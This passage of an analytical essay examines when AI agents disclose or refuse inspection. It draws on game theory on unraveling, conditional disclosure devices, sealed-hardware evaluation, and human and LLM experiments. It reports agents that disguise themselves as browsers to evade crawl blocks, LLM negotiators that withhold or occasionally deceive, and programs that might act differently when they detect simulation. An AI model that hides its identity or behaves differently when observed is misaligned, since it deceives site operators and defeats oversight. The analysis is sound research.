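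AI agents could easily be in a similar position. An agent's code might reveal how well its owner can manage without a deal, but also a flaw that lets outsiders manipulate the agent. In Clifton's version, an agent can't reveal its strength without also revealing a secret military technology. Clifton notes that unraveling would often work again if the agent could reveal only its strength.

### When the inspector sets the terms

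In the war example, the proposer sees the evidence before making its offer, and this alone removes the reward for opening. Ali and colleagues study the general problem, in which an informed party discloses some evidence and the other side then chooses the price or the terms.

The purchasing agent's instructions contain the highest price its owner will pay. Suppose this maximum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller has no costs and makes a single offer. If every buyer keeps its instructions closed, an offer at price p is accepted with probability 1 − p, and the seller earns the most, 1/4 on average, by charging 0.5. Buyers with maximums above 0.5 keep the difference between their maximum and the price, so the average surplus across all buyers is 1/8. If every buyer opens its instructions, the seller charges each one its maximum. Every sale goes through, the seller earns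 1/2 on average, and buyers get no surplus.

Both outcomes are equilibria. In the open one, the seller assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 1 and charges it 1, so a buyer gains nothing by going silent. In the silent one, the seller charges any buyer who presents evidence the highest value consistent with it. A buyer who proves a value of 0.8 pays 0.8 instead of 0.5, and one who proves 0.3 pays 0.3 and is no better off than before. The seller holds the same sceptical belief in both cases, but buyers in the silent outcome stay silent because none of them gains by proving its value. In the original unraveling argument, the best member of any silent group did gain by doing so.

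In an equilibrium between these two, buyers with values below 0.5 open and the rest stay silent. The seller can infer that every silent buyer has a value of at least 0.5, but can't profit from knowing this, because 0.5 is still the most profitable price for that group. Ali and colleagues show that outcomes like this one, in which no sale falls through, are the only ones that survive if buyers have even a tiny preference for telling the whole truth. A buyer who would be priced out at 0.5 has nothing to lose by opening, so even a tiny preference is enough to make it open.

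Their main theorem compares the buyer's own disclosures with those of a trusted intermediary who knows the buyer's value and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the seller. Any pair of average payoffs that such a rule could produce can also arise, at least very nearly, when the buyer decides for itself what to prove. In the example, the seller's average payoff can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and the buyer's can be anything from 0 to what remains of the total of 1/2. The buyer can average more than 1/8 only if it has finer evidence than a choice between showing everything and showing nothing.

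The theorem requires that full exposure never make the informed party better off, that every message have a worst-case type to which the other side can attribute it, and that small changes in belief not change the other side's payoff too much. Each type must also be fairly rare. For instance, in some cases with only two possible values, the buyer gets nothing in any equilibrium. The seller doesn't need all the bargaining power, however. If a coin toss decided who makes the offer, the buyer's evidence would matter only when the seller won the toss, so full exposure still wouldn't make the buyer better off.

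The problem also arises outside price negotiations. Suppose a supplier wants its agent to get access to as many of a client's files as possible. The client would ideally share 40 files and likes sharing 80 as much as sharing none. If the supplier's agent could read these preferences in the client's instructions, it would ask for 80, and the client would be no better off than without a deal. Ali and colleagues analyse bargaining of this kind between a proposer and a party with a veto.

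Ali and colleagues also apply the theorem to insurance, where one worry is that people who are free to show their genetic test results will in effect have to. In 2008, the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on such results. In the model from Ali and colleagues, the freedom to disclose can leave customers better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches. Even with the same customers and insurer, refusing to show a test result can be ordinary in one equilibrium and ruinous in another.

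### Reading a refusal

By Bayes' rule, an agent's refusal multiplies the odds that it is bad by the share of bad agents that refuse, divided by the share of good agents that refuse. Suppose that half of all agents are bad and that 90% of the bad ones refuse. If 9% of the good ones also refuse, a refusal raises the probability that an agent is bad from 50% to 91%. If 60% of the good ones refuse, it raises the probability only to 60%. Bad agents refuse equally often in both cases, but a refusal is stronger evidence in the first because good agents had little reason to refuse.

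The planner that asked to inspect the summariser should therefore work out what a good summariser would lose by being inspected. That depends on what the planner would see besides the summariser's reliability, and whether it could use that information to bargain down the fee. A planner that pays a fixed price and looks only at an error rate can reasonably treat a refusal as evidence that the summariser is unreliable, but one that demands the full prompts and then negotiates should expect good summarisers to refuse too.

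The summariser will say that it has trade secrets to protect, but this is cheap talk, and a poor summariser would say the same. Clients would learn more from proof of the cost. In the earlier example with costs of 0.1 and 0.4, clients who couldn't tell the costs apart valued every silent agent at 0.29. If agents could prove their costs at no extra cost, clients would value a silent agent at 0.4 if it proved the high cost, and at 0.1 otherwise, because they would assume its cost was low. Unraveling would then reveal the agents' reasons for refusing, though the quality of many agents would stay hidden.

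Some reasons for keeping an agent closed are easier to prove than others. An owner can show a confidentiality clause from another client's contract without revealing anything the clause protects. It is harder to prove that a prompt is worth stealing, since the obvious way is to show the prompt.

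## Opening in part or on conditions

An agent can prove some facts about itself and keep others hidden, which is partial disclosure. It can also allow full inspection once the other side is bound to use what it learns only as agreed, which is conditional disclosure. Either can remove the drawbacks that lead good agents to refuse inspection.

### Showing strength without the weak point

In the war example, a strong country turned inspectors away because they would have learned its weak point along with its strength. Suppose it can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. The proposer then offers it 0.6, exactly what it expects from fighting, so it prefers proof to war if it also gets even a tiny share of what peace saves. A strong country therefore proves its strength, the proposer can infer that a silent one is weak and offer it 0.2, and nobody fights.

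In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) explain that the remaining secret does no damage because the peaceful split depends only on strength. The proposer doesn't need to know where the weak point is, and the other country gains nothing by lying about it. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that AI agents may be unable to divide their information this way if their neural networks have no cleanly separated modules.

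Proving selected facts has limits even when it is technically easy. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. He buys it thinking it is a forklift, but it is an elephant. The proof was sound, but he hadn't known what else to ask. Sometimes the proof alone can give away the secret. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

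### Proving a range

The purchasing agent whose instructions contain its owner's highest price gained nothing by opening them to the seller, because the seller then charged that price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) shows that a buyer can do better if it can prove something less exact about its maximum. As before, the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller has no costs.

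If buyers must disclose either the exact maximum they would pay or nothing, no buyer does better than if disclosure were impossible. A buyer who discloses pays its full maximum, so every buyer with a maximum above the price for silent buyers stays silent. The seller then has no reason to charge silent buyers less than 0.5, its best price when nobody discloses.

Suppose instead that buyers can prove their maximum lies in a certain range. In one equilibrium, buyers whose maximum is above 1/2 prove only that, buyers whose maximum is between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that it is in that range, and so on, with each range half the size of the last.

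| Buyer's maximum | Share of buyers | Price | Average gain in this range | Contribution to buyers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 |

Each row adds a quarter as much as the row above, so the total is 1/8 × 4/3, or 1/6, up from 1/8 without disclosure. The seller's average revenue also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because every buyer now buys. Buyers above 1/2 pay the same price as before, and nearly all the others, who had been priced out, now gain something.

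The seller charges the bottom of each range because a higher price would lose too many sales. A buyer with a maximum of 0.4 would like to pay 1/8, but it can't prove that its maximum is below 1/4. If it proved a different range, such as 0.3 to 0.4, the seller would assume the top of that range and charge 0.4. The groups don't unravel because the buyer at the bottom of each one already pays its maximum and couldn't lower the price by proving that exact value.

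This works only if buyers and sellers have the same ranges in mind, because total silence is also an equilibrium. A marketplace could publish the ranges, and a purchasing agent could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

When sellers compete, all-or-nothing evidence can be enough to lower the price a buyer pays. Suppose two suppliers sit at opposite ends of a line from −1 to 1, and a buyer's distance from a supplier measures how much it loses because the product fits its needs imperfectly. If buyers disclose nothing, both suppliers charge 2. A buyer at 0.75 can show its position to the distant supplier and hide it from the near one. The distant supplier then cuts its price to zero to try to win the sale. The near supplier correctly infers from the refusal that the buyer prefers its product, but its best price against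 a free alternative is 1, half what the buyer would pay without disclosure.

### Why a pass can be better than a score

An inspector can also make opening less damaging by publishing less than it finds. Certifiers that measure quality exactly often announce only a pass. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) argues that they do this because exact grades discourage middling candidates from applying.

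Their basic example uses the same set-up as the fixed-cost model, where only agents with quality above twice the cost opened. The table shows the results when applying for a certificate costs 0.4. The last column is the average squared gap between an agent's quality and what clients believe it to be, so lower is better.

| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Quality expected without a certificate | Error |
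|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | Above 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.043 |
| A pass above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| A pass above 0.4, exact quality above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.011 |

An agent of quality 0.6 won't pay 0.4 for a certificate showing its exact quality, because it would keep only 0.2, compared with 0.4 if it stayed silent. It will pay 0.4 for a pass that puts it in a group averaging 0.75, because it then keeps 0.35, compared with 0.25 from staying silent under that scheme. A pass gives clients less detail about the agents that apply, but clients learn more overall because more agents apply. If certification cost 0.1, clients would learn less from a bare pass than from exact grades, though they would still learn more from a mixed scheme like the one in the last row than from exact grades.

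Harbaugh and Rasmusen also looked at environmental labels in OECD countries. Of 174 voluntary labels, only 5 gave exact or fine grades, while all 5 mandatory ones did. That fits the theory, since a mandatory scheme doesn't have to attract participants. But governments may also find it easier to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure.

Coarser grades make it worse to have no certificate. Exact grading leaves many decent agents without one, so clients in the example value an uncertified agent at 0.4. Under the mixed scheme, they value it at 0.2. A marketplace that wants most agents to submit to an audit should therefore consider reporting only that an agent passed, except for the best agents.

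### Devices that disclose only to each other

An agent that can't show what it wants to show without also revealing what it needs to hide can still agree to inspection on conditions. In the war example, the second country could refuse to admit inspectors until the first makes a binding commitment not to exploit the weak point and to offer a share of the territory equal to the second's chance of winning. A strong second country would then get 0.7 of the territory and the first would get 0.3, which both prefer to war.

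DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) generalise this. Each player submits a device that acts for them and can disclose their type to some players but not others. Both its actions and its disclosures can depend on the other players' devices. Their main result relies on two definitions.

- **Feasible.** Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan μ produces them. The plan specifies what everyone does for each combination of types, and it can make use of a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss. Player j of type t_j receives x_j(t_j), its average payoff under μ across the types that the others might have.
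- **Interim individually rational.** Suppose the other players team up to hold j's payoff down, using a policy τ. They know one another's types but not j's, and j doesn't know theirs. Payoffs are interim individually rational if every type of every player gets at least the most it could secure against such a policy, so that x_j(t_j) ≥ max E[u_j(t, a_j, τ)], where u_j is j's payoff and the maximum is over j's possible actions a_j. "Interim" means that j knows its own type but not the others'.

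The agreement in the war example passes the second test, because a strong country gets 0.7 from it and couldn't expect more than 0.6 against an opponent determined to fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the payoffs players can get in equilibrium are exactly those that meet both conditions. These include every efficient outcome that leaves each type with at least its guaranteed minimum, where "efficient" means that no alternative would help one player without hurting another. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The proof works as follows:

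1. Pick any plan μ that meets both conditions. Every player submits a device that discloses its owner's type to players with matching devices and to nobody else. If all the devices match, each plays its part in μ. If one player's device differs, the rest carry out τ against that player.
2. When everyone submits this device, all types come out, so the players know enough to follow μ.
3. If player j submits a different device, the others still disclose to one another but not to j. They have the information that τ requires, and j is as ignorant as τ requires. By the second condition, j then gets no more than μ would have given it.
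4. No equilibrium can give a player less than its guaranteed minimum, because the player could submit a device that ignores the others and takes the best available action.

The devices need hard evidence for this. If the second country could merely state its strength, a weak one would claim to be strong and get 0.7. Françoise Forges proved earlier that devices that can make commitments but can't verify types can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. The devices also have to withhold information from anyone who deviates. If the second country disclosed before checking that the first was bound, the first could go to war and attack the weak point as well.

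A contest from the 2022 version of the paper shows how much the combination can add. Two firms compete for a prize by spending money that neither gets back, and the higher spender wins. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its value, and their combined gain averages 1/3. If they bound themselves to spend nothing and let a coin toss decide the winner, their combined gain would average 1/2. If they agreed to let the firm that valued the prize more have it for a token bid, the average would be almost 2/3. But each firm would exaggerate its value to win, so this last agreement works only if both prove their values. Conditional disclosure makes this possible without either firm having to reveal its value to a rival that isn't bound by the agreement.

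### A program that discloses conditionally

These matching devices have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, since they cooperate only with one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that bases its choice on what other programs do. They started from Oesterheld's ε-GroundedFairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. The ε keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because some simulation eventually cooperates unconditionally and every earlier one then cooperates too.

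Their extension is called ε-GroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". It has one routine for acting and one for disclosing. Cooperating now means playing one's part in the agreed plan. With two players, the program works roughly like this:

1. The action routine runs the other program's disclosure routine. If the other program wouldn't disclose, the action routine punishes it.
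2. If the other program would disclose, the action routine cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program's action routine and cooperates only if that cooperates.
3. The disclosure routine discloses unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise it runs both of the other program's routines, and discloses only if the other program discloses and acts in line with the agreement.

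Private information makes the chain of simulations harder to stop, because a program can't carry out the agreed action if it depends on a type that hasn't been disclosed to it. So when the next simulation is due to cooperate unconditionally, the action routine runs a version of the other program's disclosure routine that halts as soon as it tries to call another program. If this version discloses, the action routine cooperates. With several players the simulations also multiply, so those at the same depth share a random draw and stop together. The programs have no access to their depth, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

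The proof that the program always finishes relies on two stopping draws in a row. If ε is 0.05, getting two in a row takes 420 levels of simulation on average. The number of calls can grow exponentially with depth, so a practical version would probably have to store and reuse results.

The small chance of disclosing unconditionally also lets a cheat sometimes get cooperation or information it hasn't earned. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by switching to another program, where u is the highest payoff in the game. That is about 11% of u if ε is 0.05 and 2% if ε is 0.01, but the smaller ε lengthens the chain to about 10,100 levels. The bound covers only payoffs within the game, so the loss could be larger if the cheat can also use the information outside the game. The program also occasionally punishes a player that would have cooperated, because the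 cut-off routine stops too early to detect this.

### Sealed boxes and forgetting

An agent's code may contain information that the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module, which others can read without seeing the rest. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself into a shared secure box. The copies would read each other in full, work out what the agents would disclose and do, and report only that. If a copy tried to send out anything that an agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, might serve the same purpose.

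Stephenson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for an inventor and an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it and doesn't need to pay afterward. Without protection, the inventor in their model therefore discloses nothing. Under an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into protected hardware, where the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea and the payment; otherwise it deletes everything.

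Suppose the idea is worth $1 million with investment, and the inventor could make $400,000 from it without an investor. In the model, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000. Without the agreement, the inventor would have made $400,000 and the investor nothing.

The inventor discloses the whole idea only if its value is below a security threshold. Suppose that three hardware providers would have to collude to steal it, that each has an even chance of escaping detection, and that each pays a $1 million penalty unless all three escape. They would then not expect to profit from stealing an idea worth up to $21 million. With a single provider, the limit would be $1 million. If the idea is worth more than the threshold, the inventor discloses only as much of it as the hardware can protect.

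*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats deletion as a commitment to forget. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but lets people remember having taken it. Two hostile countries could send generals to inspect each other's bases, negotiate the result of a war without fighting it, and then forget what they had seen. AI agents in protected hardware could do this, although people can't. Schlegel and Sun point out that the classic unraveling results assume that nobody can take back a disclosure.

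Forgetting can also benefit the side that forgets. In another of their examples, a shop offers a product to the same customer on two days, and the customer is equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 1. The shop earns 0.5 on average if it commits to forgetting a first-day sale, but only 0.45 if it will remember the sale and raise its price, because some customers then don't buy on the first day. A client may similarly persuade more agents to open by committing not to keep what it learns.

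A box that deletes its contents after the negotiation wouldn't by itself help the purchasing agent, though, because the seller sets the price while negotiating. The agent would also need the seller to be bound to a pricing rule, such as setting the price halfway between the buyer's maximum and the seller's cost.

### What exists so far

Double-blind evaluation, which runs an owner's model on an outside evaluator's questions inside protected hardware, is probably the closest thing to a sealed box in use. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August 2026, aimed partly at stopping models from seeing test questions in advance. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute entrusted unpublished questions to the system.

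This progress is recent. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an earlier report from OpenMined, describes a small trial with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic that used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* still argued in 2025 that existing methods didn't protect both sides adequately, especially evaluators.

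In these pilots, one side tests the other's model, but agents don't read each other's commitments and reach a deal inside the box. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought that no AI system or human institution had both the transparency and the ability to commit that this requires, and they left open how to build their program with neural networks. Schlegel and Sun think some simpler uses are already feasible, such as an AI filter that handles urgent messages in someone's account without exposing the rest.

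An agent also has to recognise that a box is secure before it discloses information there. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models, the newest from early 2026. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, and a judge model scored how much it disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The hardware was imaginary, so the models could judge its security only from their prompts and a simulated security check.

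| Evidence given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that there is no protected hardware | 0.30 |
| A statement that there is protected hardware | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a passed security check | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed security check | 0.09 |

The bare statement raised disclosure by almost half, although nothing backed it up. Proof added very little on average, but models reacted to it in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the check passed, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park had also tried protected negotiations in the board game Diplomacy, where the agents formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary talks. Newer models may do better, and an owner can avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the hardware and decide whether to disclose.

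### What a refusal means once secrets are safe

In the earlier example, 90% of bad agents and 60% of good ones refused inspection, so a refusal raised the probability that an agent was bad only from 50% to 60%. Suppose the planner now offers a sealed inspection that reports only a pass or a fail, and the share of good agents that refuse falls to 20%. A refusal then raises the probability to 82%, even though bad agents refuse as often as before.

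Having something to protect is therefore a weaker excuse for refusing inspection when the terms offered would protect it. The summariser can't plausibly refuse in order to keep its prompts secret if nobody would see them. It could still object that the hardware is insecure, or that its secrets are worth more than the penalties for stealing them. The planner can check some of these objections, for instance by finding out who owns the machine.

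The planner should pay most attention to the mildest terms that the summariser turned down. An agent that won't hand over its prompts but offers to take a sealed test has given little cause for suspicion. One that rejects every kind of protected inspection looks much more suspicious than it would have before such inspection existed. Agents also have some reason to suspect that a client wants the prompts for itself if it insists on reading them when a pass or fail would be enough to decide whether to hire.

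### Getting both sides to the same agreement

The folk theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that agents will reach it. Devices that ignore each other and disclose nothing can also be in equilibrium, because no player gains by submitting a conditional device if the other side's device ignores it.

Players who all want an efficient outcome may still want different ones. In the war example, both sides prefer peace to war if a strong second country gets any share between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the second country's device is set to accept no less than 0.75, and the first country's to offer no more than 0.65. Each device then treats the other as a deviator, and the countries fight even though they could have proved everything to each other. Clifton argues that better disclosure and more credible commitments can't eliminate this risk, because agents sometimes have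 to commit before they know what the others have committed to. One remedy he proposes is a series of fallback bargaining procedures for agents to try if their first commitments clash. He also warns that a modest increase in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging agents to carry out threats.

This objection is much stronger against mutual devices than against one-sided audits. If a marketplace publishes one sealed test with one pass mark, agents have little to coordinate on, and clients can draw conclusions from a refusal without relying on the folk theorem.

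Mutual devices also need compatible designs. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, so agents trained separately by different developers may not understand each other's commitments. Their program helps because it responds to what other programs do, however they are written. But the two sides still need a way to run each other's programs and a shared source of randomness, and they must be aiming for the same agreement. Each side also has to show that the program it presents controls its actions.

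If any of this is missing, a device can't distinguish an incompatible agent from one that refuses, and it penalizes both. Until developers share a standard, a client whose device fails to reach an agreement with another agent should consider incompatibility before suspecting that the agent is hiding something. The client could then offer a simpler inspection, such as a sealed test, and see whether the agent accepts.

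## Whether silence is punished in practice

Unraveling happens only if observers think worse of those who stay silent. In experiments, people do think worse of them, but often not enough to force mediocre types to disclose. They judge silence more harshly when the silent party is hiding its past behavior. There is less evidence about AI, and there are few signs that AI companies have lost business by disclosing little.

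### A secret number from 1 to 5

Jin and colleagues tested the inference in a game almost identical to the registry with five types. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In each round, the sender either truthfully reported a secret number or said nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

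The figures here come from the 2018 version of the paper. Jin and colleagues drew the same main conclusions when they published it in 2021.

| Secret number | Share of senders who reported it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 95% |

Senders with the highest numbers disclosed them, as predicted, but unraveling stopped at 2 because of how receivers guessed. In two versions of the experiment, players got no feedback between rounds. In the third, they saw the true number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff after every round.

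| Version | People | Average number when the sender was silent | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 114 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 120 | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 90 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, receivers overrated silent senders by about half a point. A sender with a 3 still lost about three quarters of a point by staying silent, but a sender with a 2 lost nothing, because receivers guessed about the same after silence as after a report of 2. They tended to guess slightly above low numbers even when they could see them. With feedback, a sender with a 2 lost about a quarter of a point by staying silent. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, receivers had almost stopped overrating silent senders, guessing 1.50 when the true average was 1.46.

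Little else helped receivers guess better. They did no better in an extra round that paid ten times as much. Playing the sender's role in other rounds didn't help either, although they withheld low numbers quite shrewdly as senders. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but those players' guesses after silence didn't improve. Receivers seem to have guessed badly because they underestimated how readily others disclose. In the version with fixed roles, for example, they thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true figure was 42%.

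Most receivers came close to either making the right inference or treating silence as no information. A simple mixture of the two reproduces the result. Suppose half the clients in the registry are naive and value any silent agent at 3, the average of all agents, while the other half work out which types are silent. If types 1 and 2 stay silent, the second half value them at 1.5, so silence earns 2.25 on average. Type 2 then prefers silence and type 3 prefers to disclose. If fewer than a third of clients are naive, silence earns less than 2, so type 2 discloses too and unraveling goes ahead.

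Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure works best when buyers quickly learn what they bought. In Mittal's example, the planner with the contract to review gets no sign that a summary is wrong. It may buy thousands of summaries, which is more practice than any person in the experiment had, but it would have to audit some of the finished work to learn what silent sellers usually hide.

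### Hiding a record of past behaviour

People were much more suspicious in an experiment where the hidden information was their partner's past behavior. Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma*, had 386 people in Brussels and Lille play 30 rounds with changing partners. The first mover could either take a safe payment or enter the game and choose whether to cooperate or defect. The second mover had more to gain by defecting. In some sessions, first movers always saw how often their partner had cooperated in earlier rounds. In others, they saw this record only if the partner chose to show it.

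Both players cooperated in 11% of rounds when nobody could see records, 26% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. Second movers showed their records 62% of the time, and those with better records did so more often.

When disclosure was voluntary, first movers cooperated 46% of the time if they saw the second mover's record and 19% if they didn't. Part of this gap exists because the records shown were mostly good. A fairer comparison is between silent second movers and those who showed similarly poor records. Silent second movers cooperated 35% of the time when their partner did. First movers who saw a record of between 30% and 40% cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 19% when they saw no record. If anything, first movers were too suspicious of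 silence, although the difference shrank to about three points when Kirchsteiger and colleagues left out the first rounds.

This suspicion appeared early, with little learning. It was stronger when the partner could choose whether to disclose. A missing record lowered first movers' cooperation by 26 points in those sessions, compared with 10 points in sessions where a record could be missing only by chance.

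Kirchsteiger and colleagues think their results differ from those of earlier experiments because players were hiding a record of their own decisions rather than a number assigned by luck. This fits the argument about hidden programs, where an observer needs much less reasoning to distrust a refusal. A planner may therefore react more strongly to a summariser that hides its history with past clients than to one that hides a test score. But the record has to be easy to interpret. Kirchsteiger and colleagues cite two studies by Kamei in which the freedom to hide undermined cooperation. Both sides moved at once in those games, so a player's defection may have been a response to a partner it expected to defect.

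### Salad dressing, health plans and films

Markets give a mixed picture, and in most of them other explanations for silence compete with naive buyers.

Salad dressing is one of the clearer cases, because producers could print the fat content on the label at little cost. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Alan Mathios of dressings before and after a US law made such labels compulsory. Before the law, many producers of fattier dressings left the figure off, and the fat content of unlabelled dressings varied widely. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels would have given them no reason to switch.

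Only about half of US health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality scores through the industry's main accreditation body. Some had their quality measured but told the body not to publish the results under their names, so cost wasn't the main reason for staying silent. Ginger Jin's research suggests that insurers used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors. The insurers that published were better on average, but some that didn't publish were better than some that did.

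These insurers could hardly have lost many customers by staying silent, because few customers react even to published scores. Jin and Alan Sorensen estimated that the ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal employees to change their choice of plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each of them, or $1.11 averaged over all the retirees.

Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens. Jin and colleagues cite research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, who found that studios do this with weaker films and that audiences don't fully infer that a withheld film is likely to be weak. Similarly, many restaurants did not display their hygiene grades until the law required it.

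The best-known evidence on restaurants is about mandatory disclosure rather than silence, and it is disputed. Dranove and Jin report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had raised earlier admissions across Southern California, so they also fell in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

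Firms that stay silent are sometimes the better ones. Benjamin Edelman found that websites carrying a seal from TRUSTe, a certifier of online privacy practices, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He attributed this to TRUSTe's failure to check applicants properly. Clients who punish AI agents for lacking a certificate will therefore harm themselves if the certificate is easy to get.

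### Language models in the sender's and receiver's seats

An AI client could avoid the mistake that people make, or make it more consistently. No published experiment appears to have had language models play a game like Jin and colleagues', in which the sender can stay silent but can't make a false report, and the receiver has to interpret the silence. Several experiments have some of these features.

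The nearest evidence on the receiver's side is a test by Bottazzi and Park. Models disclosed almost as much on an unsupported claim of security as on one backed by a passed check, but far less after a failed check. They barely punished a lack of proof, which is close to how a naive receiver behaves. However, the prompts did not suggest that the other side could have produced proof and chose not to.

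*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies the sender's side, using models as buyers in supply-chain bargaining. Each buyer was one of two types and knew which, but the seller didn't. One type withheld this information in 46.5% of its messages on average, and the other in 47.8%. If the types are equally common, silence should raise the seller's estimate that it faces the second type from 50% to only about 51%, so the seller would have almost no reason to punish it. Outright deception was rare, at 1.4% and 4.0%. However, the buyers could lie, so their honest statements weren't hard evidence. Another language model also labelled the messages, without human validation.

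Whether a model discloses may depend mostly on its instructions. *Trilemma* (2026) gave seven open-weight models a task in which they could disclose personal information, and varied a single sentence about confidentiality. Without the sentence, 71% of agents disclosed. A moderate version reduced this to 29%, and a strict one to 1%. An agent's silence may therefore reflect how cautiously its owner worded the prompt. If owners of good and bad agents all copy the same strict wording, clients can learn nothing about quality from the silence.

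Models may also fail to exploit an information advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargained over a price while one side had better information and neither could verify the other's claims. The less informed side did better. One possible reason is that a model accepts a deal once its information shows that both sides would benefit, instead of pressing for better terms. When GPT-5.2 bargained without written messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half. In most of these trials each model bargained only with a copy of itself, and one small model didn't show the effect. If the effect holds more widely, clients would have less reason to fear a counterpart's secrets or to demand disclosure.

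*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) uses a party game, The Chameleon, and finds that models reveal too much. In the version with four players and 16 possible words, three players know the secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The three win only if they identify the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret word.

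Players who ignored the secret word and always voted for whoever spoke first would pick the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the word wrongly 15 times out of 16, so they would win 23% of games. When GPT-5 played all the roles, the three who knew the word identified the chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because their hints always gave the word away. Instructions to conceal more made little difference. When Karabag and colleagues altered the models' internal activity, the models concealed more and won more often.

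The game is only indirect evidence about disclosure. Its secret is a word that three players share, rather than a fact about one player's quality. Any player can say any word, so nothing said is proof. Everyone also has to speak, so there are no refusals to interpret. Still, the game suggests that an agent trying to withhold one fact may leak it while talking about something else. A client could then learn the fact without either side having decided to disclose it.

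### Agents that don't say they are agents

Websites have begun to ask AI agents to identify themselves, which is a more basic demand than inspection. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading such rules. According to Cloudflare's post *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, undeclared ones visited while posing as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the undeclared traffic. Perplexity disputed the account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as a human customer's browser.

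In these cases hiding had consequences, but only after someone detected it. Until then, agents had a reason to hide, since a site can easily block an agent that declares itself. An undeclared agent also blends in with human visitors, who don't identify themselves either. A shop that turned away every unidentified visitor would lose most of its customers. Agents will have little to lose by staying silent until sites can tell them from people or give identified agents better access than undeclared ones.

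Identification also reveals far less than inspection does. A site operator who knows whose agent is visiting can ban the agent or sue its owner, but doesn't learn what instructions the agent follows.

### What AI companies choose to publish

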